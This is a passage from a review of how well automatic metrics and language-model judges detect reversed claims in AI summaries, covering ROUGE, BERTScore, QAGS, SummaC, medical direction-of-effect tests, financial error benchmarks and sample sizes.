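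The researchers chose summaries that had changed the tone dramatically, for example from negative to positive, so the result shows how people respond to badly distorted summaries rather than typical ones. At most 4% of the review summaries in the earlier version fully reversed the tone. The participants also spent no money, and someone about to pay for a headset might read more than the summary.

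A summary may influence people even when it adds no information. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants saw mock search results with or without an AI summary, which a model wrote using only the headlines and snippets on the same page. People who saw a summary did not spend significantly more or less time reading, so extra reading time is unlikely to explain the change in attitudes. But the experiment only compared having a summary with not having one, so it doesn't show what happens when a summary distorts its source.

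Evidence about real investors is less direct. Cheng and colleagues found that shares on which the six models disagreed more tended to have lower returns over the rest of the week. This relationship was 67% weaker during ChatGPT outages, as one would expect if some investors were trading on its answers. The outage data don't show whether those investors had read misleading summaries or asked for a forecast.

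A Harvard Business School working paper compared trading and share returns after 1,734 Wall Street Journal articles, about a third of which came with an AI summary, according to LeCompte (2026) in *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries*. *New Harvard Business School Research Takes Aim at Some of AI's Biggest Assumptions*, from the business-school news site Poets&Quants (2026), reports that such summaries are already reshaping investors' behaviour. A change in trading could mean that a summary misled investors or that it helped them understand the news faster. To tell which, researchers would need to compare each summary with its article and check whether investors traded differently when the two disagreed on the direction of an effect.

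## Do factual-consistency metrics notice a reversed claim?

Most automatic metrics change little when a summary reverses a claim, and some score a false summary above a true one. Language models used as judges do much better, but in a 2023 test even GPT-4 had more trouble with swapped antonyms, such as "decreasing" for "increasing", than with an added "not".

A useful metric has to pass two tests. Its score should drop when a summary reverses a claim (the reversal test) and stay the same when a summary rewords a claim with a negation that keeps the meaning, such as "did not help" for "failed to help" (the rewording test). Either test is easy to pass alone, since a metric can catch added negations by penalizing every "not" and can pass the rewording test by giving every summary the same score.

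### Word overlap and embeddings

ROUGE, the standard metric for summaries, compares a summary with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts shared words. If the two texts have $n_s$ and $n_r$ words and share $m$ of them, precision is $m/n_s$, recall is $m/n_r$, and the combined score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n_s + n_r}.$$

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Suppose the reference is "Revenue rose 12 percent to 4.1 billion dollars", with "4.1" counted as one word.

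| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue fell 12 percent to 4.1 billion dollars | 0.875 | 0.714 | 0.875 |
| Sales were up 12 percent, reaching 4.1 billion dollars | 0.588 | 0.400 | 0.588 |

The false summary shares seven of its eight words with the reference, while the correct one shares only five of its nine. So ROUGE fails both tests, because the reversal lowers the score only a little and the harmless rewording lowers it a lot. Adding or dropping a "not" can lower the score even less. If a summary copies a seven-word reference sentence and adds only a "not", its ROUGE-1 score is still 0.93.

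BERTScore also gives credit for similar words. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word and its context. Software then matches each word in the summary to the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities:

$$P = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(x_i, y_j).$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the embeddings of words in the summary and the reference. Swapping the two texts gives recall, and the final score combines both.

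This helps the correct paraphrase, because "sales" is close to "revenue". But "fell" is probably also close to "rose", since the two words appear in the same kinds of sentence. With invented similarities of 0.98 for each of the seven unchanged words and 0.85 for "fell" and "rose", the reversed sentence would still score 0.96.

### Question answering

Other metrics compare the summary with its source, so they don't need a reference. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced one called QAGS, which works in four steps:

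1. Software picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers.
2. A model writes questions to fit those answers, and the software keeps the 20 most probable ones.
3. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. The score is the average word overlap between the two sets of answers.

Suppose the source says that revenue rose 12 percent and the summary says that it fell 12 percent. The possible answers are "revenue", "12 percent" and "4.1 billion dollars", so one question might be "By how much did revenue fall?" If the model answers "12 percent" from both the summary and the source, the answers match and the reversal doesn't lower the score. QAGS catches the error only if the model marks the question as unanswerable from the source. It never compares "rose" with "fell" directly, because a verb can't be one of the possible answers.

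QuestEval is similar but also generates questions from the source. A later metric, QAFactEval, improves the individual steps.

QAGS was clearly better than word overlap at measuring factual accuracy in general. On one set of news summaries, its scores correlated at 0.55 with human judgements of accuracy, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE-2. Those judgements covered every kind of factual error, though, so the correlations don't show how well QAGS detects reversals.

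### Entailment and claim checking

Entailment metrics come closest to measuring the right thing, which is whether the source supports the claim. FactCC is a classifier trained on sentences from news articles and on altered copies, some of them negated. SummaC compares each summary sentence with each source sentence and combines the results. AlignScore uses a model trained on several related tasks, such as entailment and question answering. MiniCheck uses a model trained on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims.

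Many of these methods score a summary of $m$ sentences in roughly this way:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{k} M(s_j, d_k),$$

where $M(s_j, d_k)$ is how strongly passage $d_k$ supports summary sentence $s_j$.

Both operations can hide a reversal. Taking the maximum lets a sentence score well if any one passage supports it. If an annual report says that revenue fell in 2024 and rose in 2025, a summary that wrongly says "revenue fell" for 2025 may get a high score from the 2024 passage. Averaging can hide a reversal even when the reversed sentence gets a low score. If 19 sentences score 0.90 and one reversed sentence scores 0.05, the summary still scores 0.86. It therefore helps to check the lowest sentence score as well as the average when looking for reversals.

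### Language models as judges

The simplest judge is a chatbot that is given the source and the summary and asked for a score or a yes-or-no verdict. More elaborate judges split the summary into individual claims and check each one, as in the scoring of web-searching health agents. A judge can compare "rose" with "fell" directly, but its verdict also depends on the instructions and the model's training data.

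### How metrics score planted errors

Researchers test whether a metric notices a reversal by planting an error in a correct summary and comparing the scores of the two versions. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) contains 889 pairs of news summaries that differ by a single error, which people introduced through small edits. Its closest category to a reversal is the predicate error, such as writing that a footballer "discouraged" a teammate from signing a contract when he had "urged" him to, but the category also includes changes that don't reverse anything.

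The table covers 116 predicate errors that people made using information already in the article. The third column gives the share of pairs in which the faulty version scored lower than the correct one. The last column gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct summary outscores a randomly chosen faulty one.

| Metric | Method | Faulty version scored lower | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | Word overlap | 51.7% | 51.6% |
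| BERTScore | Embeddings | 81.0% | 55.2% |
| QuestEval | Question answering | 69.0% | 56.0% |
| QAFactEval | Question answering | 79.3% | 66.7% |
| FactCC | Entailment | 49.1% | 50.1% |
| SummaC | Entailment | 61.2% | 53.4% |
| BARTScore | Probability of the summary given the source | 96.6% | 60.7% |

(In this test, ROUGE and BERTScore compared the summary with the article instead of a reference.)

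BARTScore ranked nearly every pair correctly, yet its AUC was only 60.7%. An error usually lowers the score a little, but scores vary much more among correct summaries. The AUC matters more in practice, because someone checking a real summary doesn't have a correct version to compare it with. By AUC, every metric except QAFactEval was close to guessing, and QAFactEval was not very good.

FactCC did no better than chance, even though its training data included negated sentences. Poor training examples may be part of the reason. *AMRFact* introduced a filter that removes altered summaries that still mean the same as the original or have drifted too far from the article. Retraining a model on FactCC's data after this filtering raised the model's accuracy at detecting errors of all kinds from 57.4% to 65.8%.

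Their own training data contained many predicate errors, some of them reversals. Leaving out the predicate errors lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 66.0%, a small drop with overlapping confidence intervals. They didn't report how many reversals the trained metric detected, so it is unclear how much this kind of training helps to detect them.

### Negations are easier to catch than antonyms

*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) compared older metrics with the chatbots of the time. It started with 150 examples from FactCC's artificial data, of which 25 were negated sentences. SummaC, one of the older metrics, caught all 25 and accepted 96% of the correct examples. GPT-4 caught an average of 82% of the negations across several prompts.

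SummaC did not get a perfect score on a harder benchmark, SummEdits. Laban and colleagues built SummEdits by having GPT-3.5 Turbo make small edits to verified summaries in ten areas, including science papers and earnings calls. Human annotators then decided whether each of the 6,348 edited summaries was still correct. One edit changed "when training data is limited" to "when training data is abundant".

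The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct summaries accepted and the share of faulty ones caught. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Checker | Added negation | Swapped antonym |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 57.3% | 56.8% |
| QAFactEval | 70.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.7% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 | 92.7% | 81.3% |
| Average of all 13 checkers | 69.7% | 62.9% |

The antonym column matters more here, because a summary can usually reverse a rise or a fall without a "not". The column probably overstates how well the checkers detected antonyms. Many of the edited summaries contained several errors, so a checker could reject a summary because of a wrong name and be counted as detecting the antonym too. Average accuracy was 59.2% when a summary contained one type of error and 74.1% when it contained four.

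Even 81.3% is too low for finding rare errors. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 summaries contain a reversal, and that a judge catches 81.3% of faulty summaries and accepts 81.3% of correct ones. It would flag about 8 of the 10, along with 185 correct summaries. Only about one in 24 flagged summaries would contain a reversal, so a person would still have to check every flagged summary.

These judges also could not count reversals separately from other mistakes, so a model's "polarity error" label may only indicate an error of some kind. Laban and colleagues gave the models only faulty FactCC examples and asked them to flag one type of error at a time. When GPT-4 had to flag only negations, it found 96% of them, but just 22% of the examples it flagged were negations, compared with 20% if it had flagged every example.

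The models also sometimes judged a summary correctly but gave the wrong reason. Only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Google's Bard gave a fully correct explanation for more than half of the faulty summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged summaries more accurately than Claude 1.3 but gave about half as many correct explanations.

All of these models are now obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest. The difference between negations and antonyms may persist in newer models, because an antonym has no visible cue like "not".

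### An error in every sentence

*Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small drop in score can hide errors throughout a summary. The researchers took reference summaries of films and had GPT-4o change a few words in each sentence to make it false. The edits could be any kind of factual change, including reversals. The table also gives scores for ordinary summaries by GPT-4o mini for the same collection of films.

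| Summary | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | NarrativeFactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.4 |
| Reference with an error in every sentence | 81.6 | 92.2 | 40.8 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o mini summary | 12.7 | 60.0 | 81.1 |

ROUGE-L fell by 18 points and BERTScore by 8. Jeong and colleagues call these drops minimal, which is fair for BERTScore but less so for ROUGE-L. A summary with an error in every sentence scored more than six times as high on ROUGE-L as one that GPT-4o mini wrote in its own words.

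NarrativeFactScore, their own metric, ranked the two more sensibly. It splits a summary into atomic facts, finds the relevant scene and a list of relationships between the characters, and has GPT-4o mini check each fact against them.

The same system can also create a reversal. Jeong and colleagues use its feedback to correct summaries. In one of their examples, a summary of *The Lord of the Rings* correctly said that Sauron seeks the Ring. The system retrieved a note that Sauron was "master of Ring", labelled the claim false, and rewrote it to say that he already had the Ring and did not seek it. A second round of checking fixed the error. A company that uses a metric to correct summaries automatically therefore needs to check the corrections too.

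### Real errors and newer judges

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, used real mistakes instead of planted ones. They took faulty AI summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits and checked whether the corrections raised the scores. Scores from QuestEval and the version of SummaC they tested did not change meaningfully. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, consistently scored the corrected versions higher.

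They also trained a simple classifier to predict accuracy from surface features such as word overlap and length. Every metric did worse on the summaries that this classifier got wrong, and QuestEval and SummaC had some of the sharpest drops. A summary with one reversed verb is likely to be in that group, because nearly all of its words match the source.

Later results for judges don't separate reversals from other errors. On *SummExecEdit* (2024), a benchmark of summaries that language models edited to make them harder to check, the best detector was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 73% accuracy. When a model also had to explain the error, the best score was 0.49 out of 1, from Claude 3 Opus.

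The closest evidence on current models comes from the study of commercial AI scribes. Claude Opus 5 accepted far more of the possible errors, including polarity errors, under lenient instructions than under strict ones, so a judge's verdicts can depend heavily on its instructions. The researchers had not planted the errors, so the study doesn't show how many real reversals the models missed.

Yoon and colleagues found that current models also still struggle with negated questions. A judge's task should be easier because it has the source and the summary side by side. The finding is a reason to test current judges on reversed claims, but it doesn't show that they would fail.

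### Negations that keep the meaning

For the rewording test, Ramprasad and Wallace had a GPT-4 model rewrite summaries in ways that should not affect their accuracy, such as simplifying them or using synonyms. One rewrite added negations without changing the meaning. For example, a sentence saying that an author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day was changed to say that the author "did not realize" it was not on that day.

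MiniCheck often gave the negated versions lower scores, as did UniEval, a metric that has a language model answer a yes-or-no question about accuracy. The GPT-4o mini judge was somewhat sensitive to negation but still distinguished real corrections from harmless changes.

Adding filler to a summary could also raise its score. When Ramprasad and Wallace added the meaningless fragment "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary was accurate, the scores from SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck rose by about 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as they did after a real correction. In one example, MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 when the fragment was added at the end. Filler could therefore restore much of the score that a summary loses for a reversed claim.

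*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated the rewording experiment on 711 human-written summaries of long documents (human rights judgments, science fiction stories and computer science papers). GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways, including one that added "logically equivalent negations". The table shows the average score before and after the negation rewrite.

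| Metric | Legal | Fiction | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 → 0.40 | 0.56 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.19 |
| UniEval | 0.82 → 0.39 | 0.68 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.32 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.21 → 0.20 |
| SummaC, simple version | 0.38 → 0.22 | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.18 → 0.13 |
| SummaC, trained version | 0.33 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.22 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.03 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.02 |

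MiniCheck and UniEval appear to fail the rewording test badly. Their scores fell by 40% to 56%, although an ordinary paraphrase changed them by no more than 0.04.

But many of the negated rewrites may not have kept the meaning. Mujahid and colleagues used an entailment model to compare each rewritten summary with the original. The model labelled 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated versions as contradictions, compared with at most about 5% for the other six kinds of rewrite. They argue that a sentence can look like a contradiction on its own even when the summary as a whole keeps its meaning.

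Their printed example doesn't support that explanation very well. The original says that certain neural networks "learn from observations of fluid dynamics", and the rewrite says they "do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics". Elsewhere, a problem that "remains unsolved" in the original "remains solved" in the rewrite. GPT-4o reversed several claims despite clear instructions to preserve the meaning.

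If many of the negated summaries were wrong, the lower scores from MiniCheck and UniEval in the table were correct, and the metrics whose scores hardly changed missed real reversals. AlignScore even gave the negated fiction summaries slightly higher scores than the originals. The entailment model may also have misclassified harmless negations as contradictions, so its 54% to 68% is not a reliable count either. Someone would have to check the rewritten sentences by hand to find out how many are wrong.

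Ramprasad and Wallace's evidence against MiniCheck and UniEval is more convincing because their summaries were shorter and their example keeps its meaning. They also checked some, but not all, of the rewrites.

In the stress test, AlignScore's average for the same original legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when the metric was also given two sentences on either side of each retrieved source sentence. A fixed pass mark of, say, 0.5 would accept many of these summaries only when the extra sentences were included.

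### When the judge disagrees with the source

A model that judges summaries should check each one against its source, even if the source is wrong. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with encyclopedia facts and altered versions of them. For each fact, they gave the GPT-4o mini judge either a true document or one rewritten to support a false claim. The judge then scored one summary that matched the document and one that did not.

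| Document | Summary that matches | Summary that does not match | Wrong summary scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True claim | False claim | 0.2% |
| Altered | False claim | True claim | 3.1% |

When the document contradicted the model's prior knowledge, the judge scored the unsupported summary higher about 15 times as often. The average gap between the two summaries' scores also narrowed, so the effect extended beyond the few cases in which their order changed.

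The same thing could happen with a surprising trial result. Suppose a trial finds that a popular supplement raises the risk of fractures, and a summary says it lowers the risk. The judge may miss the reversal because its training biases it toward the benefit. The same bias may have caused the summarizer's mistake, in which case the judge is weakest on the errors the summarizer is most likely to make. Using a different company's model as the judge may not help much if both models were trained on similar text.

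Still, 3.1% is a low rate, and it comes from a small 2024 model tested on documents that contradict well-known facts. Most unexpected trial results are more plausible than the claims in those documents.

Specialized metrics can have the same weakness. The AMRFact paper examines 50 faulty summaries that its metric had accepted. Of these, 14 contained information that was missing from the article, and in 8 of those 14 the added information was true. One correctly called a rugby player a former captain of Wales, although the article didn't mention it. The paper suggests that the metric may have been relying on facts from its training.

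### Which metrics pass?

| Type of metric | Reversal test | Rewording test |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | Fails | Fails, since any rewording lowers the score |
| Embeddings (BERTScore) | Mostly fails: the score usually drops, but too little to identify a faulty summary | Not tested with negations |
| Question answering (QAGS, QuestEval) | QuestEval mostly fails, the related QAFactEval does somewhat better, and QAGS is untested on planted reversals | Unclear: QuestEval is fairly stable, but it hardly responds to corrections either |
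| Entailment (FactCC, SummaC) | Fails, except on very simple negations | Unclear for SummaC, not tested for FactCC |
| Claim checking (AlignScore, MiniCheck) | Not tested on planted reversals | MiniCheck fails on short documents; AlignScore is unclear |
| Language model as judge | GPT-4 passes for most negations and does less well on antonyms | GPT-4o mini mostly passes |

The verdicts apply to general-purpose metrics, not to the few designed to check the direction of an effect. They also come from separate experiments. Of the judges tested, GPT-4 did best on planted reversals in 2023, and GPT-4o mini handled rewording well in 2024, so no single judge has passed both tests in these studies.

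The studies also provide little evidence about medicine. The planted errors were mostly in news, film plots, meetings and business documents, and none of the benchmarks separates reversed treatment effects from other word swaps. A judge that catches "fell" in place of "rose" in an earnings call might still accept "improved survival" for a trial in which survival got worse, especially if it would predict that the drug works.

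## Which tests measure direction itself?

A few tests of medical summaries check directly whether the summary gives the right direction of effect. The clearest published count, for a model built in 2021, is one reversal in 89 findings. A single reversal is too few to show whether reversals happen more often in one direction than the other. Benchmarks for errors in financial text have no separate category for a reversed direction.

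### A distance between directions

The early medical tests build on a task called Evidence Inference. A model reads the report of a randomized trial, finds the sentence reporting the result for a particular treatment and outcome, and labels the result as an increase, a decrease or no change.

DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *MS²*, used these labels to grade summaries. They collected 20,000 medical reviews and the 470,000 studies behind them, then trained two small models to write a review's conclusion from the studies' abstracts. Their metric, ΔEI, works in three steps:

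1. Software lists the treatments and outcomes in the review and pairs every treatment with every outcome.
2. For each pair, a classifier estimates the probability of an increase, a decrease and no change, once from the reviewers' conclusion and once from the model's summary.
3. The metric measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities and averages it over all the pairs.

If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $M$ is their average, the distance for one pair is

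$$d(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k\ln\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k\ln\frac{Q_k}{M_k}}.$$

When the classifier is certain both times, the distance is 0 if the labels match, and if they differ, each sum equals $\ln 2$ and the distance is $\sqrt{\ln 2}$, or about 0.83. That explains the three reference points in the paper, which are 0.0 if all the directions match, 0.42 if half do and 0.83 if none do. Both models were slightly below 50% consistent.

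The ΔEI distance is 0.83 for any mismatch, so it can't distinguish a reversed effect from a report of no change. If a review found fewer deaths, a summary gets the same penalty for saying that deaths rose as for saying that they did not change.

The three labels also don't cover uncertainty. According to one review, nobody had adequately documented the effect of vitamin B12 tablets in patients with severe neurological symptoms. The classifier labelled this "no change", so the metric treated missing evidence as a null result even before grading any summary.

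DeYoung and colleagues also left out the comparison treatment, because the texts rarely name it. So their classifier would probably miss an error like DeepSeek V3's with the cholera vaccine, where the model compared two doses against a booster schedule instead of against a placebo.

### One reversal in 89 findings

People then checked the directions in a random sample of 150 reviews, of which 133 had a usable conclusion. They added a label for insufficient evidence.

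| Reviewers' conclusion ↓ / Summary → | Increase | Decrease | No change | Insufficient evidence | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Increase** (82) | 56 | **0** | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| **Decrease** (7) | **1** | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **No change** (5) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Insufficient evidence** (39) | 19 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

The summary and the reviewers agreed in 67 of the 133 cases. The model reversed one of the 89 conclusions that had a definite direction, a rate of 1.1%. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as 6%.

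Invented directions were far more common. Of the 44 conclusions without a direction, 24 gained one in the summary, and 22 of those became increases. This could reflect a bias towards good news, since the annotators used "increase" for a positive effect on the outcome. A model that had only learned the most common answer would also make these errors, because most of the reviews with a direction reported an increase.

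Some of the mismatched summaries may also describe the abstracts accurately, since the classifier assigned individual studies the same direction as their review only 53.8% of the time.

### Do summaries follow the balance of the evidence?

A summary of several studies should change when the evidence changes, but not when only the order of the studies changes. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) tested models up to GPT-4 for both properties, using film reviews and medical trials.

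For films with mixed reviews, researchers deleted some of the positive or negative ones and checked whether the summary's tone changed to match. For most models, the tone shifted little unless the reviews changed a lot. The correlation between the tone of GPT-4's summaries and the critics' verdict was 0.90 with all the reviews and 0.68 after the deletions. One possible reason is that the models had memorized the original verdicts in training.

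The medical version used 139 Cochrane reviews whose trials conflicted. The researchers removed trials until the pooled result changed from significant to nonsignificant or the reverse. GPT-4's summaries matched the new result 53% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary reviews. An older model, PlanSum, scored 74% on the altered reviews, apparently because it almost never reported a significant effect.

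Shuffling the trials also changed whether some models reported a significant effect. GPT-4 was steadier than most.

This experiment can't detect a reversal, because its medical labels record only whether an effect was significant. "The drug significantly raised deaths" and "the drug significantly lowered deaths" get the same label. The labelling tool, RobotReviewer, matched the statistical result for only 69% of human-written summaries. Always answering "not significant" would have done about as well, since only about a third of the reviews found a significant effect.

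The tool may give higher scores to overconfident summaries. GPT-4 scored slightly higher than human authors on one of the two accuracy measures, and the researchers suggest this is because GPT-4's strong, direct opening statements were easier to classify.

### Human ratings of direction

People can label direction fairly consistently. In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023), annotators recorded the direction in each Cochrane conclusion and, separately, in the summary. Two annotators who checked the same summaries agreed on direction about 90% of the time, but on the strength of the reviewers' claims only 54% of the time.

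The study covered 597 summaries from six systems. The table ranks the systems from 1 (best) to 6. For overall preference, five raters chose which of two summaries more accurately reflected the reviewers' conclusion.

| System | ROUGE | ΔEI | Direction, judged by people | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| BART-large | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
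| LED-base-16k | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| BART | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

ITTC-2 came first on both ROUGE and ΔEI but last on direction. Wang and colleagues describe some of the metric rankings as anti-correlated with human judgements. The rank correlation between direction and either metric is about −0.26, where −1 would be the exact opposite order. With only six systems, this is hard to distinguish from no relationship.

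The scores of individual summaries are better evidence, because there are hundreds of them. ROUGE's correlation with agreement on direction was 0.007. The correlation for ΔEI, which was designed to measure direction, was −0.060. The sign is right, because a lower ΔEI is better, but the correlation is close to zero.

The raters' overall preferences were no better. Their rank correlation with direction was 0.03. The raters seem to have paid more attention to fluency and to whether the summary covered the right patients, treatment and outcome. Researchers who want to measure direction therefore have to ask about it separately.

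Stock phrases make the problem worse. Some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries, and the systems had copied most of their long repeated phrases from the training summaries. One of these phrases was "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". That phrase alone determines the direction of the reported finding, so a system that repeats it will be right whenever the evidence is insufficient.

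### What replaced these tools

Newer tests have mostly replaced the classifier with a large language model. MedEvidence makes a model choose the direction from a fixed list, and SciConBench has another model check each fact in an answer. *MetaSyn* (2026), which tests AI agents on published meta-analyses, gives each conclusion one of three directions and has an automatic evaluator score it. Pairs of people agreed on direction 93.5% of the time, and the evaluator agreed with people 91.2% of the time.

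The evaluator's agreement with people is good enough to compare systems that differ a lot, but not to measure rare reversals. If one in ten of its disagreements with people were a false reversal, those errors alone would add almost 0.9 percentage points to the measured rate, nearly doubling a true rate of 1%.

The choice of labels still matters. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a collection of 88 clinical reviews labelled positive, negative or mixed. A review that found no difference doesn't clearly fit any of these labels, so the test can't show whether a model turns null results into benefits. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), which gives models counterfactual medical evidence, offers the four options needed: higher, lower, no difference and uncertain. But one of its prompts instructs the model to lean towards "uncertain" if the evidence seems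 implausible. In a test of summaries, a model could follow that instruction and fail to report a surprising result.

Researchers also don't always check the evaluator. *This Treatment Works, Right?* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the direction of other models' answers. The researchers did not systematically check these labels by hand, so the labels' error rate is unknown. They had tested Gemini on 216 MedEvidence questions, where it scored 66.7%. That score probably understates its ability to label direction, because working out a review's conclusion from trial abstracts is harder than reading the direction of a finished answer.

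### Financial benchmarks

In finance, the usual approach is to plant errors in a document and see whether a model finds them. Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, did this with the financial statements of 43 large US companies. A program picks one figure $v$ and moves it up or down at random by $m$ percent:

$$v' = v \pm |v|\cdot\frac{m}{100}.$$

In most of the benchmark, $m$ is between 0.5 and 20. One category uses larger changes, with 25% given as the example. The benchmark never turns a profit into a loss, because that would take a change of more than 100%.

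Lowering a figure by 5% can reverse the direction of a small yearly change. If revenue rose from $100 million to $104 million, lowering the later figure by 5% gives $98.8 million, which turns the rise into a fall. Panda doesn't report how often such reversals happen, so its results can't show whether models notice them.

In the main test, 14 models or model versions checked 62 statements with a planted error and 43 clean ones. Nine of them wrongly flagged 95% to 100% of the clean statements. Seven of those nine, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every statement they saw, so they caught every planted error but had an accuracy of 59%.

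The prompt probably caused many of these false alarms. Its checklist included a check that cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets, but the statements left out other current assets. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 correctly added the three items to $18.2 billion, then flagged an error because the reported total was $35.0 billion. Panda has written a prompt with a warning about missing items but has not yet used it to compare the models.

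Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors with no false alarms, partly because of a flaw in the test. The altered figures often had decimals where the others were whole numbers. After rounding removed this clue, it found 79% of the errors.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents *FinED-Bench*, a benchmark of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors. It has 15 error types but no separate type for reversed direction. Some reversals could count as a "conflicting expression", since the paper's example of that type inserts a "not" ("The project is not eligible for bidding, and is now open for public bidding"), and others could count as a "numerical inconsistency".

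GPT-4o, the best model in the main test, found 68% of the conflicting expressions and 60% of the numerical inconsistencies. But only 32% of its reports of conflicting expressions were correct, and only 9% of its reports of numerical inconsistencies. He et al. also tested GPT-5 on 56 English documents, where it found half of all the errors, but they don't break that result down by type.

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) comes closer because it checks AI answers against company filings. It divides claims into six types, including "comparative". Comparative claims made up 16.8% of the 4,847 claims in the test set. Of these comparative claims, 22.1%, or about 180, were hallucinated, a label that covers both claims the filings contradict and claims nobody could verify. The printed example is a summary that gives revenue growth as 15% when it was 8%, so the size is wrong but the direction is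 right.

Rereading those 180 or so claims and counting the reversals would give a first estimate of how often financial answers reverse direction. Guo and colleagues trained their detector on answers from OpenAI models. When it checked answers from other companies' models, it lost the most accuracy on comparative claims, a drop they attributed to varied phrasing. A detector that judges claims such as "rose" or "fell" well in one model's answers may therefore do worse on another's.

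### How a 95% score can hide a reversal

Many of these benchmarks report the share of claims that are correct. A summary with 20 claims scores 95% whether its only mistake is a reversed direction or a wrong date.

Averaging over many summaries also hides how many of them contain a reversal. If a model reverses 1% of its claims independently and makes no other errors, its average score is 99%, but about 18% of its 20-claim summaries contain a reversal ($1 - 0.99^{20}$).

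A reader who acts on the main finding of each summary needs a third figure, the share of main findings that are reversed. A test can report all three figures from the same data if the graders record which claim was wrong and how.

### How many claims a test needs

Finding no reversals is weak evidence that they are rare unless the sample is large. If the true reversal rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent claims is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest reversal rate still reasonably compatible with finding none.

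| Claims checked, none reversed | Highest compatible reversal rate |
|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row is a real case from *LUMEN* (2026), which describes an automated system for systematic reviews that had "100% directional agreement" with published meta-analyses. The figure is based on 13 outcomes. A system that gets the direction wrong one time in five would still have about a 5% chance of matching all 13.

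Estimating a low rate precisely takes many more claims. To measure a rate $p$ to within $d$ with 95% confidence, a study needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

claims. The doctors who checked GPT-4's clinical notes found negation errors in 0.43% of sentences. Measuring that rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 16,400 sentences, slightly more than the 12,999 they read.

A study's ability to detect a bias toward one kind of reversal depends on how many reversals it finds. If one kind is twice as common as its opposite, a study in which both have equal opportunity to occur needs about 70 reversals for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 0.43% of claims are reversed, that requires about 16,000 claims, or 800 summaries of 20 claims each.

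Even these numbers are too low if errors cluster within documents. In the test of commercial scribes, 16 false denials of swelling or redness came from only four consultations. A researcher learns less from twenty claims in one document than from one claim in each of twenty documents, so a test should use many varied documents.

Small differences between models need the same caution. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which scores AI agents by their agreement with recent Cochrane conclusions, doesn't rank one model above another when their scores differ by less than it can reliably detect. Its AI judges have not yet been compared with physicians.

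### What an adequate test would contain

None of these benchmarks pairs each finding with its opposite. Such pairs would stop a model from scoring well by using a stock phrase or always giving the more common answer. The examples below are invented.

| Original source | Mirror image | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths fell (risk ratio 0.80, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.91) | Deaths rose (1.25, 1.10 to 1.43) | A harm reported as a benefit, or the opposite |
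| More patients recovered (1.25, 1.10 to 1.43) | Fewer patients recovered (0.80, 0.70 to 0.91) | "Higher" treated as bad, or "lower" as good |
| Deaths did not differ significantly (0.95, 0.80 to 1.13) | Deaths did not differ significantly (1.05, 0.88 to 1.25) | A null result reported as a benefit or a harm |
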